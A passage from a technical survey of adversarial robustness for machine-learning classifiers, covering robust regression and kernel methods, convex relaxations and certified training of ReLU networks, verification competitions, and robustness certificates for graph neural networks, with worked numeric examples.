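When a norm ball is the only limit, every example has the same penalty, ε‖w‖∗, and much faster methods are available. For logistic loss under a max-norm limit, the difficulty is that the penalty has a kink wherever a weight is zero. Ribeiro and colleagues move the kink out of the objective by adding one variable:

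minimise (1/N) Σ_i φ(m_i − ελ) subject to λ ≥ ‖w‖∗.

The new variable is, up to a scaling constant, the multiplier λ from the dual of the norm-ball problem, now chosen together with the weights. The objective is smooth, so the learner can take a gradient step and then move to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. For the max-norm, finding this point requires sorting the weights once. After k steps, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/k, or 1/k² with momentum, compared with 1/√k for a method that computes the worst perturbation and differentiates through it.

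For regression, the worst-case squared loss is (|e| + ε‖w‖∗)², where e is the clean error. Ribeiro and colleagues use the identity

(a + s)² = min over η between 0 and 1 of [ a²/η + s²/(1 − η) ],

whose minimum is at η = a/(a + s). With a = 2 and s = 1, the best η is 2/3, and the terms are 6 and 3. For a fixed η, the loss is a weighted sum of squares, so training alternates between weighted ridge regression and updating the values of η. A small constant prevents division by zero when an error or a weight vanishes.

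In the max-norm version, the paper has ε where the identity gives ε². Implemented as printed, the objective has a radius of √ε instead of ε, which is ten times too large when ε is 0.01.

On genetic data from 504 lines of wheat, the method finished in under five minutes, while a general convex solver hadn't converged after a day. Its predictions explained 35% of the variance, about as much as a lasso tuned by cross-validation (38%). The radius came from a default rule that doesn't require knowing the noise level. When the inputs were attacked, robust training did better on all seven regression data sets, sometimes by a wide margin. On the abalone data, its R² was 0.18, while the lasso's was −0.37, which is worse than predicting the average.

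Others have since reused the approach. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) applies the same alternating scheme to separate regressions. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) adapts it to a Wasserstein budget shared by all examples and also gives a saddle-point version, which is convex in the weights and concave in the adversary's variables.

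These solvers don't handle box constraints. Under a box constraint, each example has its own reaches and its own λ_i, so a single shared variable is no longer enough for an exact answer.

### Kernel classifiers

A kernel measures the similarity between two inputs, and a kernel classifier scores an input by its weighted similarities to the training examples. The score f(x) is linear in the learned coefficients but usually not in x, so the adversary's problem is no longer a linear program. Feature deletion is especially hard to handle because each deletion changes the kernel.

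One way around this is to let the adversary directly perturb the kernel's internal features, in which the score is linear. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, show that the worst-case squared loss is then (|y − f(x)| + ε‖f‖)², where ‖f‖ is the norm that the kernel defines. They train with the alternating scheme just described, using kernel ridge regression at each step.

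The result is also an upper bound for input perturbations that move the input's internal features by at most ε. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), this holds for Euclidean changes of up to √(ln(2/(2 − ε²))/γ). The paper's table has ε in place of ε², which makes the protected region too large when ε is below 1. With γ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the correct radius is about 0.07, while the printed formula gives 0.23. The bound can be loose because the adversary may use internal features that no real input produces.

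Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, keep the perturbation in the input. Over a small distance, f is nearly linear, with its gradient ∇f(x) in place of w. A max-norm adversary can therefore change the score by about ε‖∇f(x)‖₁. Multiplying this by the slope of the loss would make the problem non-convex, so they replace the slope by its largest possible value, which is 1 for the logistic loss:

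minimise Σ_i [ φ(y_i f(x_i)) + ε‖∇f(x_i)‖₁ ] + (c/2)‖f‖².

The training problem is convex because the gradient of f depends linearly on f. The algorithm for solving it expresses each 1-norm as a maximum over perturbations between −ε and ε. It then alternates between improving the classifier and moving the perturbations along the gradient, clipping them to that range. It stores one perturbation for each feature of each example, about as many numbers as the deletion program has box multipliers.

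The bound is loose. In the linear running example with ε = 0.1, the true worst-case logistic loss is about 0.39, and the bound is 0.87. The extra term penalises confidently classified examples as much as doubtful ones. For a linear classifier it is a lasso term, so the method loses what distinguished the adversarial penalty from ordinary regularisation. For a curved f, the formula also ignores the curvature, so it is only approximately an upper bound, for small ε. It can guide training but can't certify a prediction. The paper's version of the problem is also not convex when there are more than two classes.

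In their experiments, this training made kernel classifiers harder to attack, but the most striking result came from a classifier trained without it. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, they let attacks change each pixel by up to 40/255. A Gaussian kernel classifier trained with ordinary logistic loss kept 73.4% accuracy, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained convolutional network. The same kernel with squared loss kept only 12.5%.

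The logistic version was less accurate than almost all the other models on clean images. Such a large difference between two classifiers with the same kernel might mean that the attacks missed perturbations that exist. Yadav and colleagues tested for this with attacks that don't use gradients and found no sign of it for these classifiers, but they have no certificates to settle the question.

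## Bounding the worst-case loss of a neural network

The adversary of a neural network still looks for the smallest margin, but the margin is no longer linear in the perturbation, so the penalty formula no longer gives the largest drop in the margin.

A network with two hidden ReLU units is enough to show the problem. The first unit's input is the score from the running example, h₁ = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ + 0.5x₄ − 1.5. The second unit has the same weights and a bias that is lower by 1, so its input is h₂ = h₁ − 1. Each unit outputs z = max(0, h). The network's score is z₁ − z₂ + 0.8, and the label is +1, so the score is also the margin.

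At the unperturbed input, h₁ is 1.4 and h₂ is 0.4, so the margin is 1.8. With every feature between 0 and 1 and a budget of B = 1, the adversary can lower h₁ by 2.8 or raise it by 1.5, so h₁ ranges from −1.4 to 2.9. The margin is 0.8 when h₁ is negative, rises to 1.8 as h₁ increases from 0 to 1, and remains 1.8 for larger h₁. The smallest margin is therefore 0.8, which is positive, so no allowed perturbation changes the prediction.

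A linear approximation at the unperturbed input misses the drop. Both units are active there and their slopes cancel, so the gradient is zero and so is the approximate penalty, whatever the budget. One of the two training methods in *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training* (Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues, 2021) uses such an approximation. The method works well for small perturbations, but it can't certify robustness.

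They also explain that the standard tools of robust optimisation don't apply because a network's loss is generally neither concave nor convex in the perturbation. Duality gives an exact reformulation if the loss is concave, and there are methods that give safe upper bounds if it is convex.

An exact answer is still possible in principle. Each unit is either on or off, and the network is linear for any fixed combination of states. The adversary could therefore solve one linear program per combination, but with 100 hidden units there can be about 10³⁰ combinations.

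### Relaxing a ReLU unit

Suppose we know that a unit's input h stays between ℓ and u for every allowed perturbation. If u is at most 0, the output is always 0, and if ℓ is at least 0, the output always equals h. Both cases are linear. Only an unstable unit, with ℓ < 0 < u, causes trouble. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, replace the equation z = max(0, h) for such a unit with three inequalities:

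z ≥ 0, z ≥ h, and z ≤ s(h − ℓ), where s = u/(u − ℓ).

Together they describe a triangle with corners at (ℓ, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU curve over this range. The adversary now chooses both the perturbation and the outputs of the unstable units, each within its triangle. This extra freedom cannot raise the smallest margin, so the optimum of the relaxed problem is a lower bound on the true smallest margin. Because the triangle constraints are linear, the relaxed problem is a linear program.

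The first unit has ℓ = −1.4 and u = 2.9, so its upper line has slope 2.9/4.3, or about 0.67. If it were the only hidden unit, the relaxation would not loosen the bound, because the unit's smallest and largest outputs, 0 and 2.9, occur at corners of the triangle, which lie on the ReLU curve.

The second unit's input ranges from −2.4 to 1.9, so its upper line has slope 1.9/4.3, or about 0.44. The adversary tries to make z₁ small and z₂ large, but both depend on h₁. In the real network, z₂ is zero whenever z₁ is. In the relaxed network, the adversary can set h₁ = 0, which makes z₁ = 0 and h₂ = −1, and then choose z₂ = 0.44 × 1.4 = 0.62, the largest value the triangle allows. The relaxed margin is 0.18, which is still positive but well below the true margin of 0.8.

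### A dual solution from one backward pass

This linear program has a variable for every unit, and each wrong class needs its own program. Solving them all at every training step would take far too long. Wong and Kolter instead construct feasible multipliers directly, without a solver, in a pass from output to input that closely resembles backpropagation.

The pass keeps track of how the margin depends on each layer. Suppose a is the margin's coefficient on the output z of an unstable unit. Attach multipliers p, q and κ, all non-negative, to the three inequalities. The adversary is minimising, so we subtract each multiplier times its slack:

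az − pz − q(z − h) − κ( s(h − ℓ) − z ).

Since z is now unrestricted, the minimum is finite only if the coefficients of z cancel, which requires p + q = a + κ. The remaining expression, (q − κs)h + κsℓ, depends only on the unit's input.

If a is positive or zero, the best κ is zero, and q can be any fraction α of a. If a is negative, the best choice is p = q = 0 and κ = −a. The backward pass therefore follows simple rules:

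| State of the unit | New coefficient, on h | Constant added to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Always off | 0 | 0 |
| Always on | a | 0 |
| Unstable, a ≥ 0 | αa, with α from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Unstable, a < 0 | sa | −asℓ, which is negative |

Each h is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a bias. Multiplying the coefficients of h by those weights gives the coefficients of the previous layer's outputs, and the bias terms go into the constant. At the input, this gives a linear function v·x′ + d that is at most the margin for every allowed input x′.

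Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. Wong and Kolter set α = s, which treats positive and negative coefficients alike and makes the whole pass linear. In the two-unit network, this choice gives

margin ≥ 0.67h₁ − 0.44(h₂ + 2.4) + 0.8 = 0.23h₁ + 0.18.

At h₁ = −1.4, the right side is −0.14, so the bound fails to certify a safe prediction. Setting α = 0.44 cancels the h₁ term and raises the bound to 0.18, which is the optimum of the linear program and certifies the prediction. Modern verifiers tune slopes such as α by gradient ascent.

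### Where the box and budget enter

So far the derivation has used the form of the input constraints only through ℓ and u. Wong and Kolter let each feature change by at most ε, so the last step is to subtract ε‖v‖₁. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) derive the dual one layer at a time, which extends it to networks with skip connections and other kinds of unit. In their version, the input constraints appear in a single term, the smallest value of v·x′ over the allowed inputs. They note that "any sort of input constraint can be used" if this term can be bounded.

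For a box and a budget, the one-example formula gives the term exactly. The bound becomes

smallest margin ≥ v·x + d − P(v),

where P(v) is the one-example penalty with v in place of w. The reaches r_j now depend on the signs of v, not on those of any one unit's weights. With α = s in the example, v is 0.23 times the original weight vector, or about (0.70, −0.47, 0.23, 0.12). The value at the unperturbed input is 0.51 and the penalty is 0.65, which gives −0.14 again.

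The same formula gives the range of each unit's input. In the first hidden layer, these inputs are linear in x, so their ranges are exact. For a unit in a later layer, we treat its input as the margin and run the backward pass twice, once for each end of the range. We work through the layers in order because each layer's ranges depend on those of the earlier layers.

The box therefore tightens the bound in two places. If we ignored it in the example, the two ranges would grow to [−1.6, 4.4] and [−2.6, 3.4], and the best possible α would give a margin of −0.11. That negative margin would not prove that the network is safe, although the calculation with the box does.

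Finding the ranges takes most of the time. Wong and Kolter's method needs a pass for every input feature and every unstable unit, so the computation can grow with the square of the network's size. Their MNIST classifier took about five hours to train, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. Wong and colleagues estimate the 1-norms from a small number of random vectors, so the computation grows linearly instead. Training uses these estimates, and the exact bound can replace them at test time. The box and budget penalty P(v) is not a 1-norm, so this method of estimation does not directly apply to it.

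The second method of Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues needs no ranges when there is a budget on the sum of absolute changes and no box. This prevents loose ranges in early layers from making later ones looser. The method splits the network into convex and concave parts and reduces the search over perturbations to 2n candidates, two directions for each of the n features. Memory becomes a problem, though, because a small colour image with 3,072 inputs needs 6,144 candidates. In their experiments, the method was the most robust for large perturbations.

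### From margins to cross-entropy

Classifiers with several classes usually train on the cross-entropy loss. If m_k is the score of the right class minus the score of wrong class k, the loss is

ln( 1 + Σ_k e^(−m_k) ).

The loss falls as any m_k rises, so replacing each m_k with a lower bound J_k gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Each J_k takes one backward pass to compute, and there is one for each wrong class. Wong and Kolter prove this upper bound for any loss that depends only on differences between class scores and never falls when a wrong class's score rises relative to the right one's.

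With two classes, the cross-entropy is the logistic loss. The two-unit network then has these bounds:

| Method | Smallest margin | Worst-case loss | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.80 | 0.37 | |
| Relaxation with the best α | 0.18 | 0.61 | Yes |
| Relaxation with α = s | −0.14 | 0.77 | No |
| Separate range for each unit | −1.10 | 1.39 | No |

The last row combines the smallest z₁ with the largest z₂, as if the adversary could achieve both at once. This is interval bound propagation, which takes the least computation of the methods in common use.

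With more than two classes, the bound can also be loose because different perturbations may minimise different margins. Suppose two wrong classes have margins 1 + t and 1 − t, and the adversary can choose t between −1 and 1. Each margin can reach 0, so the bound is ln 3, or 1.10. But they can't both reach 0 at once, and the true worst-case loss is 0.76. This example has no ReLU, so the bound can be inexact even for a linear classifier with more than two classes.

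Every step of the calculation, including the ranges, is differentiable almost everywhere, so a learner can minimise the upper bound by ordinary gradient descent, as in the linear case. This method is called certified training. The bound holds at every training step, even before training converges.

### The original experiments

Wong and Kolter compared certified training with ordinary training on four data sets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), phone-sensor readings of human activities, and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The attack in the table is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps along the gradient and returns to the allowed set. All figures are test error rates, and each feature can change by at most ε.

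| Data | ε | Training | No attack | Under attack | Proven upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | Ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| | | Certified | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | Ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| | | Certified | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| Human activities | 0.05 | Ordinary | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| | | Certified | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
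| SVHN | 0.01 | Ordinary | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| | | Certified | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

The true worst-case error lies between the values in the last two columns. These values differ by less than two percentage points for the certified MNIST network, but the bound is useless for the ordinary one. The activity classifier has the narrowest gap and only one hidden layer, which is consistent with the bound getting looser with each layer.

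The only other guarantee for MNIST at the time was an error of at most 35%, which came from concurrent work on a method limited to two-layer networks. Wong and Kolter also searched for the largest ε they could certify for each test image. This ε was about 0.007 for images that the ordinary network classified correctly, and about 0.1 after certified training.

The certificate is also useful for new inputs, whose true labels are unknown. If the network's prediction provably stays the same within ε of an input, that input can't be a perturbed version of an example that the network would have classified differently. A system that flags every uncertified input will catch all such attacks, but it will also flag some unperturbed inputs.

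### How loose the bounds are

The relaxation's looseness depends heavily on ε and on how the network was trained. Wong and Kolter drew the exact set of reachable outputs for small random networks with two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 units. The relaxed set nearly matched the exact one at ε = 0.05 but was much larger at ε = 0.25. A larger ε makes more units unstable and enlarges the triangle for each unstable unit.

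Passing separate intervals from layer to layer gave far looser bounds than the relaxation. In one of these networks, the first output could vary only from 1.81 to 1.85. The relaxation came close to that range, but the intervals gave −11.68 to 13.47, which is more than 600 times as wide.

Wong and Kolter's bound is loose both because it uses the triangles and because it fixes α. To measure the looseness from fixing α, they solved the linear program exactly for MNIST images. The fixed α was very close to optimal for the certified network, but much further from optimal for ordinary and random ones.

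Certified training makes the bound tight by changing the network. After training on MNIST, few units were unstable, and about 90% of the units in the third hidden layer were always off. This makes the calculation faster and more accurate, but a unit that is always off contributes nothing to the network's output.

### What certified training costs in accuracy

Wong and colleagues found that their networks were over-regularised, with many weights and filters at exactly zero. On CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) with ε = 2/255, their best single network had a guaranteed error of 46.1% and an error of 31.7% without an attack. At 8/255, these errors rose to 78.2% and 71.3%, respectively.

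They then tried a cascade, in which each new network trains only on the examples that earlier ones couldn't certify. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, this lowered the guaranteed upper bound on adversarial error to 36.4% but raised the error on clean images to 35.9%.

A certified network can do worse under attack than a network without guarantees. In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) used AutoAttack to compare several certified methods with adversarial training, which trains on the perturbed examples that an attack finds. On CIFAR-10, the best certified method had up to 25 percentage points more error on clean images than adversarial training and up to 15 points more under attack. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the gaps reached 35 and 20 points. Certified training did better under attack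 only on MNIST with a limit on each pixel.

Attacks give only a lower bound on the worst-case error, so the adversarially trained networks may be less robust than they appear. I don't think that explains the gap in clean accuracy, though, since clean accuracy is measured without attacks.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues attribute the gap to unstable units. In experiments on synthetic data, the gap widened as the budget grew, as the classes moved closer together, and as the adversary could choose from more directions under a fixed budget. All three changes affect how many units are unstable.

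Earlier work had found that training with crude interval bounds often produced better networks than training with tighter relaxations. De Bartolomeis and colleagues found the reverse for Euclidean budgets and for small limits on the change to each pixel, where Wong and Kolter's relaxation did best. They didn't test budgets on the sum of absolute changes.

Certified training has improved since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give results for networks trained with a recent method that mixes interval bounds with attacks:

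| Data and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

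At 2/255, the best single network of 2018 had a clean accuracy of 68.3% and a certified accuracy of 53.9%. Some of the improvement since then comes from better verification, because the 2018 figures rely on one dual bound per margin and the new ones rely on a long search. The wide network at 2/255 may be the more robust of the two. Its certified accuracy is about six points lower, but the share of its test images that the verifier left undecided is nearly eight points higher.

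### Branch and bound

Branch and bound closes the gap between the relaxed bound and the true worst case. When a bound is too loose, the verifier picks an unstable unit and splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. In each case that unit is linear and needs no triangle relaxation. The verifier bounds both cases, discards any whose lower bound on the margin is positive, and splits the rest again.

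In the two-unit network, one split on h₁ is enough to find the exact worst-case margin, 0.8. If h₁ is at most 0, both units are off and the margin is 0.8. If h₁ is at least 0, then z₁ = h₁ and h₂ lies between −1 and 1.9. The second unit's upper line now has slope 1.9/2.9, so z₂ is at most 0.66h₁. The margin is therefore at least 0.34h₁ + 0.8, which is never below 0.8.

The split helps only if the verifier also updates the second unit's range. With the old range of −2.4 to 1.9, the bound would stay at 0.18 in both cases. Each split adds a linear constraint on the network, here h₁ ≥ 0 or h₁ ≤ 0, with its own multiplier in the dual. Clip-and-Verify's fast solver uses such constraints to tighten the ranges.

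If the network's score used 0.5 instead of 0.8, the best α would give a bound of −0.12, and only a split would prove the prediction safe. But in the worst case, the number of cases doubles with every unstable unit, so branch and bound can still run out of time.

### Verification in 2025 and 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on the same problems with hardware of equal cost. A verifier earns points for proving a property or finding a valid counterexample, and loses 15 times as many for a wrong answer. In 2025, α,β-CROWN came first, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In the winner's name, α refers to the multipliers for the slopes of the relaxation and β to those for the splits.

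α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track. It settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and it combines several known techniques with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. PyRAT was third with 1,813.6. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools still combine linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors.

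SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, does not use branching. It runs an attack and then computes linear bounds, including a version with tuned slopes. It proved 544 properties, about a quarter of the winner's total. On 60 problems from the certified networks in the last table, SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN each found 11 counterexamples, but SuperSimple found no proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 27.

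These figures overstate the value of branching for everyday use. Several benchmarks leave out problems that simple linear bounds can solve, and the 60 problems deliberately include many hard ones. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor. On a benchmark of fully connected image classifiers with short time limits, it completed 21 proofs, compared with 25 for the winner.

Time is still a serious constraint. α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of the 60,000 test problems for the six certified networks undecided after 1,000 seconds each, or about 35 days of computing in total. The networks are also small by current standards. The two networks in the vision transformer benchmark have fewer than 80,000 parameters each. The largest network, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million, but some of its 18 problems let the adversary change only one pixel.

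The competition's rankings also provide little information about budgets, because most of the robustness problems give each input its own range, which is a box without a budget. The older problem format couldn't express general linear constraints. A version introduced in 2026 can, so future competitions could include problems with both a box and a budget.

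## Per-node and global budgets on a graph

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. Each layer replaces a node's numbers with a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours' numbers, multiplies the result by learned weights and, except at the output, applies a ReLU. After two layers, the prediction for a node depends on the features of every node up to two links away. An adversary can therefore change the prediction for one paper by making small edits to several nearby papers, without editing the paper itself.

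This calls for two budgets besides the box: a global budget on changes across the whole neighbourhood, and a local budget on changes to any one node, since heavy edits to a single paper would stand out. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, gave the first certificates for this setting. In their data, each feature is 1 if a particular word occurs in the paper and 0 if it doesn't. The adversary can switch at most q features of each node and at most Q features in total, so Q is the global budget we called Γ for ordinary examples. The small cap on each change that is usual for images would be useless here, because any cap below 1 rules out every change.

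### Solving for both budgets at once

Trying every allowed set of changes would take far too long, so Zügner and Günnemann relax the problem in two ways. They let each feature take any value between 0 and 1, with the budgets limiting the sum of absolute changes. They also replace each unstable ReLU with Wong and Kolter's triangle relaxation. The backward pass then works as in an ordinary network, except that it also carries coefficients from each node to its neighbours. At the input, it gives a lower bound on the margin that is linear in the features of nearby nodes.

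Let Δ_nd be the amount by which switching feature d of node n lowers this bound. This gain is the size of the feature's coefficient if the switch goes in the harmful direction, and zero otherwise. If t_nd is the fraction of the switch that the adversary makes, its problem is to

maximise Σ Δ_nd t_nd subject to Σ_d t_nd ≤ q for every node n, Σ t_nd ≤ Q, and 0 ≤ t_nd ≤ 1.

The dual has a multiplier η_n for each local budget, ρ for the global budget, and Ψ_nd for each upper limit of 1. It is to

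minimise Qρ + q Σ_n η_n + Σ Ψ_nd subject to ρ + η_n + Ψ_nd ≥ Δ_nd, with all multipliers non-negative.

The best Ψ_nd is max(Δ_nd − η_n − ρ, 0). This is the one-budget penalty with ρ + η_n in place of λ, so the amount subtracted for each change now differs from node to node.

Zügner and Günnemann prove that the other multipliers also have a closed form. In each node, keep the q largest gains. Then take the Q largest of all the gains kept. Their sum is the penalty, ρ is the smallest gain taken, and η_n is max(0, o_n − ρ), where o_n is the smallest gain kept in node n. (If Q exceeds the number of gains kept, the global budget has no effect and ρ is zero.)

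We can check this by putting the multipliers into the dual. If o_n is above ρ, the terms for node n add up to

q(o_n − ρ) + Σ (Δ_nd − o_n) = Σ (Δ_nd − ρ),

where the sums cover its q kept gains. If o_n is at most ρ, then η_n is zero and the terms add up to Σ (Δ_nd − ρ) over the node's gains above ρ, all of which it kept. Adding Qρ therefore gives exactly the sum of the Q gains taken. An allowed perturbation attains this value, so both it and the multipliers are optimal.

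The greedy algorithm needs only a small change when features can move by different distances. It goes through all the nodes' features in decreasing order of weight and moves each one as far as its reach, its node's remaining budget and the remaining global budget allow. A single ordering is enough because all the features under each local budget also count toward the global one. The same method exactly solves the earlier four-feature example with a joint limit on features 1 and 2, where coordinate ascent could get stuck.

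### Two nodes with three features each

Suppose the target node has one neighbour, and both have the features (1, 0, 1). The target's features have weights 3, −2 and 1, as in the running example. The neighbour's features count a quarter as much, which can happen in a graph convolutional network when the neighbour has many other links. With no hidden layer, a bias of 0.9 and the label +1, the margin is 4 + 1 + 0.9 = 5.9. Each possible switch lowers it by this much:

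| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Neighbour | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Let q = 2 and Q = 3. The adversary keeps 3 and 2 in the target and 0.75 and 0.5 in the neighbour, then takes the three largest of these values. The margin falls by 5.75, to 0.15, so the prediction is safe. The multipliers are ρ = 0.75, η = 1.25 for the target and 0 for the neighbour, and Ψ = 1 for the target's first feature. The dual value is 3 × 0.75 + 2 × 1.25 + 1 = 5.75, which equals the fall in the margin.

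Leaving out either budget loses the certificate:

| Limits besides the box | Drop in margin | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|
| q = 2 and Q = 3 | 5.75 | 0.15 |
| Q = 3 only | 6.0 | −0.1 |
| q = 2 only | 6.25 | −0.35 |
| None | 7.5 | −1.6 |

The order of the two selections matters. A program that first took the three largest gains overall (3, 2 and 1) and then kept at most two per node would compute a drop of only 5. The adversary can achieve a larger drop, so 5 would not be a valid bound.

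The multipliers aren't unique here, as at the breakpoints of the one-budget problem. Any ρ from 0.5 to 0.75 is optimal with a suitable η. Multipliers usually aren't unique when the features are binary and the budgets are whole numbers.

### Why a gap can remain

The closed-form solution switches only whole features, so for a fixed linear bound, allowing fractional features doesn't change the minimum. The binary and fractional minima can differ in the full relaxed problem, where the slopes for the ReLU units are also free, so Zügner and Günnemann's theorem that they are always equal is false as stated.

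A single node with one feature x shows this. The feature is 0, and the adversary may switch it to 1. Two hidden ReLU units receive x − ½ and ½ − x, and the margin is the sum of their outputs, |x − ½|. Both allowed values of x give a margin of ½, even when the ReLUs are relaxed. The fractional value x = ½ gives a margin of 0, so the relaxed minimum is 0 and the certificate fails.

The proof constructs a binary perturbation that minimises the linear bound at the best slopes. In the example, those slopes make the bound equal to 0 for every x, so x = 0 and x = 1 both minimise it. But the relaxed margin at those points is ½. (Torkamani's theorem on linked objects failed for a similar reason.) The certificates remain valid but can be looser than the theorem implies. This adds to the looseness that the ReLU triangles cause even for binary features.

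### Certificates for and against robustness

The selected features also give a candidate attack. Zügner and Günnemann switch all the selected features with positive gains and run the exact network on the result. If the prediction changes, the node is not robust. A positive lower bound proves that it is robust. Otherwise, the node stays undecided.

They tested networks with one hidden layer of 32 units on three citation graphs: Cora-ML with 2,995 papers, Citeseer with 3,312 and PubMed with 19,717. After ordinary training, at most 30% of the nodes were undecided at any value of Q. Q = 12 allows a small edit, twelve changed words in total across all the papers within two links of the target. At that budget, they certified 54% of the nodes on Cora-ML and proved about a quarter non-robust. On Citeseer, they certified only 17% and proved two thirds non-robust.

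Nodes were more robust when most nodes within two links had the same predicted class. Nodes with a medium number of links seemed most robust. Having few neighbours gives each one more influence, while having many gives the adversary more places to attack.

Choosing the slopes by optimisation instead of by Wong and Kolter's fixed rule hardly changed the certificates. With the fixed rule, the largest certifiable Q fell by an average of 0.54 on Cora-ML, 0.18 on Citeseer and 2.3 on PubMed. One reason is that the ranges for the first hidden layer are exact. Each unit's input there is linear in the features, so the same two-step selection finds its largest and smallest values. Deeper networks would need cruder ranges for the later layers.

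### Training on labelled and unlabelled nodes

The lower bounds J_k, one for each wrong class k, can replace the margins in the cross-entropy loss, as they do for ordinary networks. Zügner and Günnemann worry that this robust cross-entropy loss makes a network overconfident, because it keeps rewarding larger worst-case margins after the prediction is already safe. Their robust hinge loss stops at a chosen margin M:

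Σ_k max(0, M − J_k).

The training loss adds this term to the exact network's ordinary cross-entropy. For labelled nodes, M is ln 9 (about 2.2), which corresponds to nine-to-one odds against each rival class.

Only a tenth of the nodes in these experiments have labels, but the hinge loss can include the rest by treating the network's own predictions as labels. Because some of those predictions are wrong, Zügner and Günnemann use a smaller M for these nodes, about 0.41, which corresponds to odds of three to two. The table compares three kinds of training, with robust training at Q = 12 and the unlabelled nodes included in the hinge loss.

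| Data | Training | Average largest certified Q | Certified at Q = 12 | Accuracy, labelled | Accuracy, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | Ordinary | 6.77 | 17% | 100% | 67% |
| | Robust cross-entropy | 18.62 | 58% | 99% | 69% |
| | Robust hinge | 18.48 | 76% | 99% | 68% |
| Cora-ML | Ordinary | 16.36 | 54% | 100% | 83% |
| | Robust cross-entropy | 38.58 | 77% | 100% | 83% |
| | Robust hinge | 35.58 | 91% | 100% | 83% |
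| PubMed | Ordinary | 5.82 | 15% | 99% | 86% |
| | Robust cross-entropy | 50.68 | 62% | 88% | 84% |
| | Robust hinge | 47.56 | 63% | 90% | 86% |

Robust training helps a great deal and barely reduces accuracy on unlabelled nodes, whereas certified training on images reduces accuracy much more. The hinge loss's advantage comes from the unlabelled nodes. Without them, the hinge loss certified 54% of nodes on Citeseer and 74% on Cora-ML, slightly fewer than robust cross-entropy.

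The robust Citeseer network has no certificate for 24% of its nodes, although Zügner and Günnemann write that an attack with Q up to 12 "cannot do any harm" to the network. A certified prediction can also be wrong. On Cora-ML, the robust network labels about 85% of all nodes correctly and 91% have a certificate, so at least about 6% of the nodes have a certificate for a wrong label.

These figures are also a weaker test of the two budgets together than they seem. The local budget was 1% of the number of features, which allows 28 changes per node on Cora-ML, 37 on Citeseer and 5 on PubMed. At Q = 12, the local budget therefore has no effect on the first two graphs. On PubMed, the adversary must spread the 12 changes over at least three nodes.

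### Attacks on the edges

An adversary may find it easier to add or remove links than to change a node's features. In *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019) study this attack on a network with two separate stages. An ordinary neural network first computes each node's class scores from that node's own features. Each node's final scores are then an average of all nodes' scores, weighted by personalised PageRank.

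Personalised PageRank describes a random walk from the target node. At each step, the walker follows a random link with probability 0.85 and otherwise returns to the target. The weight of a node is the share of time the walker spends there. The target's margin is linear in these weights, but the weights depend nonlinearly on the links. An adversary who controls some edges, called "fragile", tries to steer the walk towards nodes whose scores favour the wrong class.

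With only a local budget of b_v changes to the outgoing links of each node v, Bojchevski and Günnemann find the exact worst case by policy iteration:

1. For the current links, compute how much reward a walk from each node collects on average before it returns to the target. The reward at a node is the amount by which its own scores favour the wrong class.
2. At each node, find the changes to the original links that would raise this total, and make the best b_v of them.
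3. Repeat until the set of changed links stays the same.

The most damaging links out of a node don't depend on where the walk began, so the same altered graph is the worst case for every target. One run for each pair of classes is enough to certify every node, so Cora-ML, with seven classes and 2,995 nodes, needs at most 49 runs. Even with 10,000 fragile edges, the algorithm finished in a few iterations and a few seconds.

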